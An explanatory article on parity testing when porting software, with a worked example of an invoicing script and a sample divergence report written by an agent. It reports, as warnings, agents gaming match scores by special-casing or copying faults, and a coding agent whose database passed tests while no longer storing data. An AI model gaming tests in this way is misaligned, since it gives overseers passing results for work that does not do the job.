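Passing every test may not be enough. An Anthropic engineer released a Rust library that lets programs call one another over a network. It passed all of the roughly 12,800 official tests, but the engineer's post about it, *Zero-copy protobuf and ConnectRPC for Rust*, calls this "far from sufficient for production".

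Claude can answer the same question differently each time, so two versions of the Messages API that each send it the same question can return different responses even if the port is perfect. A tester can avoid this by recording Claude's replies once and giving them to both versions, so that any remaining difference comes from the API code. The same method works for any program that depends on unpredictable input, such as exchange rates from a website.

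At Anthropic, teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the Python and Rust versions. But a fix can make two versions match and still be bad. An agent trying to raise the match rate might add a special case for one customer's requests, or copy a fault that the team wants to remove. A judge that only counts matches would accept either change, so a person should review the fixes as well as the score.

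The owner of the invoicing script can run a small version of this check. For a month, both versions process each night's orders, but only the old one sends invoices. The port saves its invoices to a separate folder. If all goes well, the port can start with a few customers before it takes over completely.

If the port goes badly, the owner can keep the old script. Anthropic notes that teams used to spend quarters or years on a migration and end up worse off than before if it reached only 90% parity. Now, at worst, the team deletes the new code and tries again.

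### What a match can't establish

A match shows that the port behaves like the old program on the inputs compared, but not whether the owner wants that behaviour. If the invoicing script drops refunds, a port that also drops them will match it on every order file, whether or not the script should drop them. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method under the heading "parity preserves bugs". To find out whether a program is correct, they would need a specification that doesn't come from the program.

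*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database six times faster. The new version passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each answer on request. Stoica and his colleagues say such a failure can come from a gap between what people want and what they write down, or from a gap between test conditions and real use.

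More live traffic can close the second gap. Real customers' data wouldn't have followed the pattern, so the fake database would have failed on the first day. But live traffic can't reveal a requirement that both programs fail to meet. The port's invoices could match the script's for a year, and the owner still wouldn't learn that both drop refunds.

The comparison doesn't cover every part of the target. If the owner wanted code that a newly hired Rust programmer could maintain, she can test this by asking one to make a small change. For the rest, the agent can show her a few finished invoices and explain in plain language what it kept and changed.

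### A divergence report for the invoicing script

A divergence report lists every difference that remains between the two versions, including the permitted ones, so that the owner can object to any of them. It should also mention suspicious behaviour that the port has kept, since no comparison will reveal it. Decisions that the owner still has to make should come first. With invented results, the agent's report on the invoicing script might read:

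> Before the first live run, could you check with the accounts department whether it pays refunds separately? Both versions leave refunds off the invoices, which last year affected 41 refunds worth €6,300. The department hasn't confirmed this yet, so I've left live invoicing switched off.
>
> The new version differs from the old script in four ways:
>
> - The old script read a quantity typed as "1_2" as 12. The new version rejects the line and reports its location. Last year's orders contain no such quantity.
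> - The JSON export no longer has a space after each comma and colon. I found no program that this affects, but a saved checksum of an old export won't match a new one.
> - The export now writes a missing number as `null`. The old script wrote `NaN`, which isn't valid JSON.
> - The new version has imported your old cache file and now stores the last invoice number in its own file. If you go back to the old script, its last invoice number will need updating first, or it will reuse invoice numbers.
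>
> I wrote the new version using last year's January to August orders. When I then tested it on the September to December orders, which I hadn't seen, one invoice was a cent too high, and I fixed the cause. Both versions then ran on 20 nights of new orders, and all 1,000 invoices matched. The new version processes December's orders in two seconds, within the ten-second limit.
>
> To test the comparison, I planted 37 faults in the new version, and the comparison caught 33. The four it missed were all in the handling of damaged order files, so the invoices will need a close check if a file arrives damaged.
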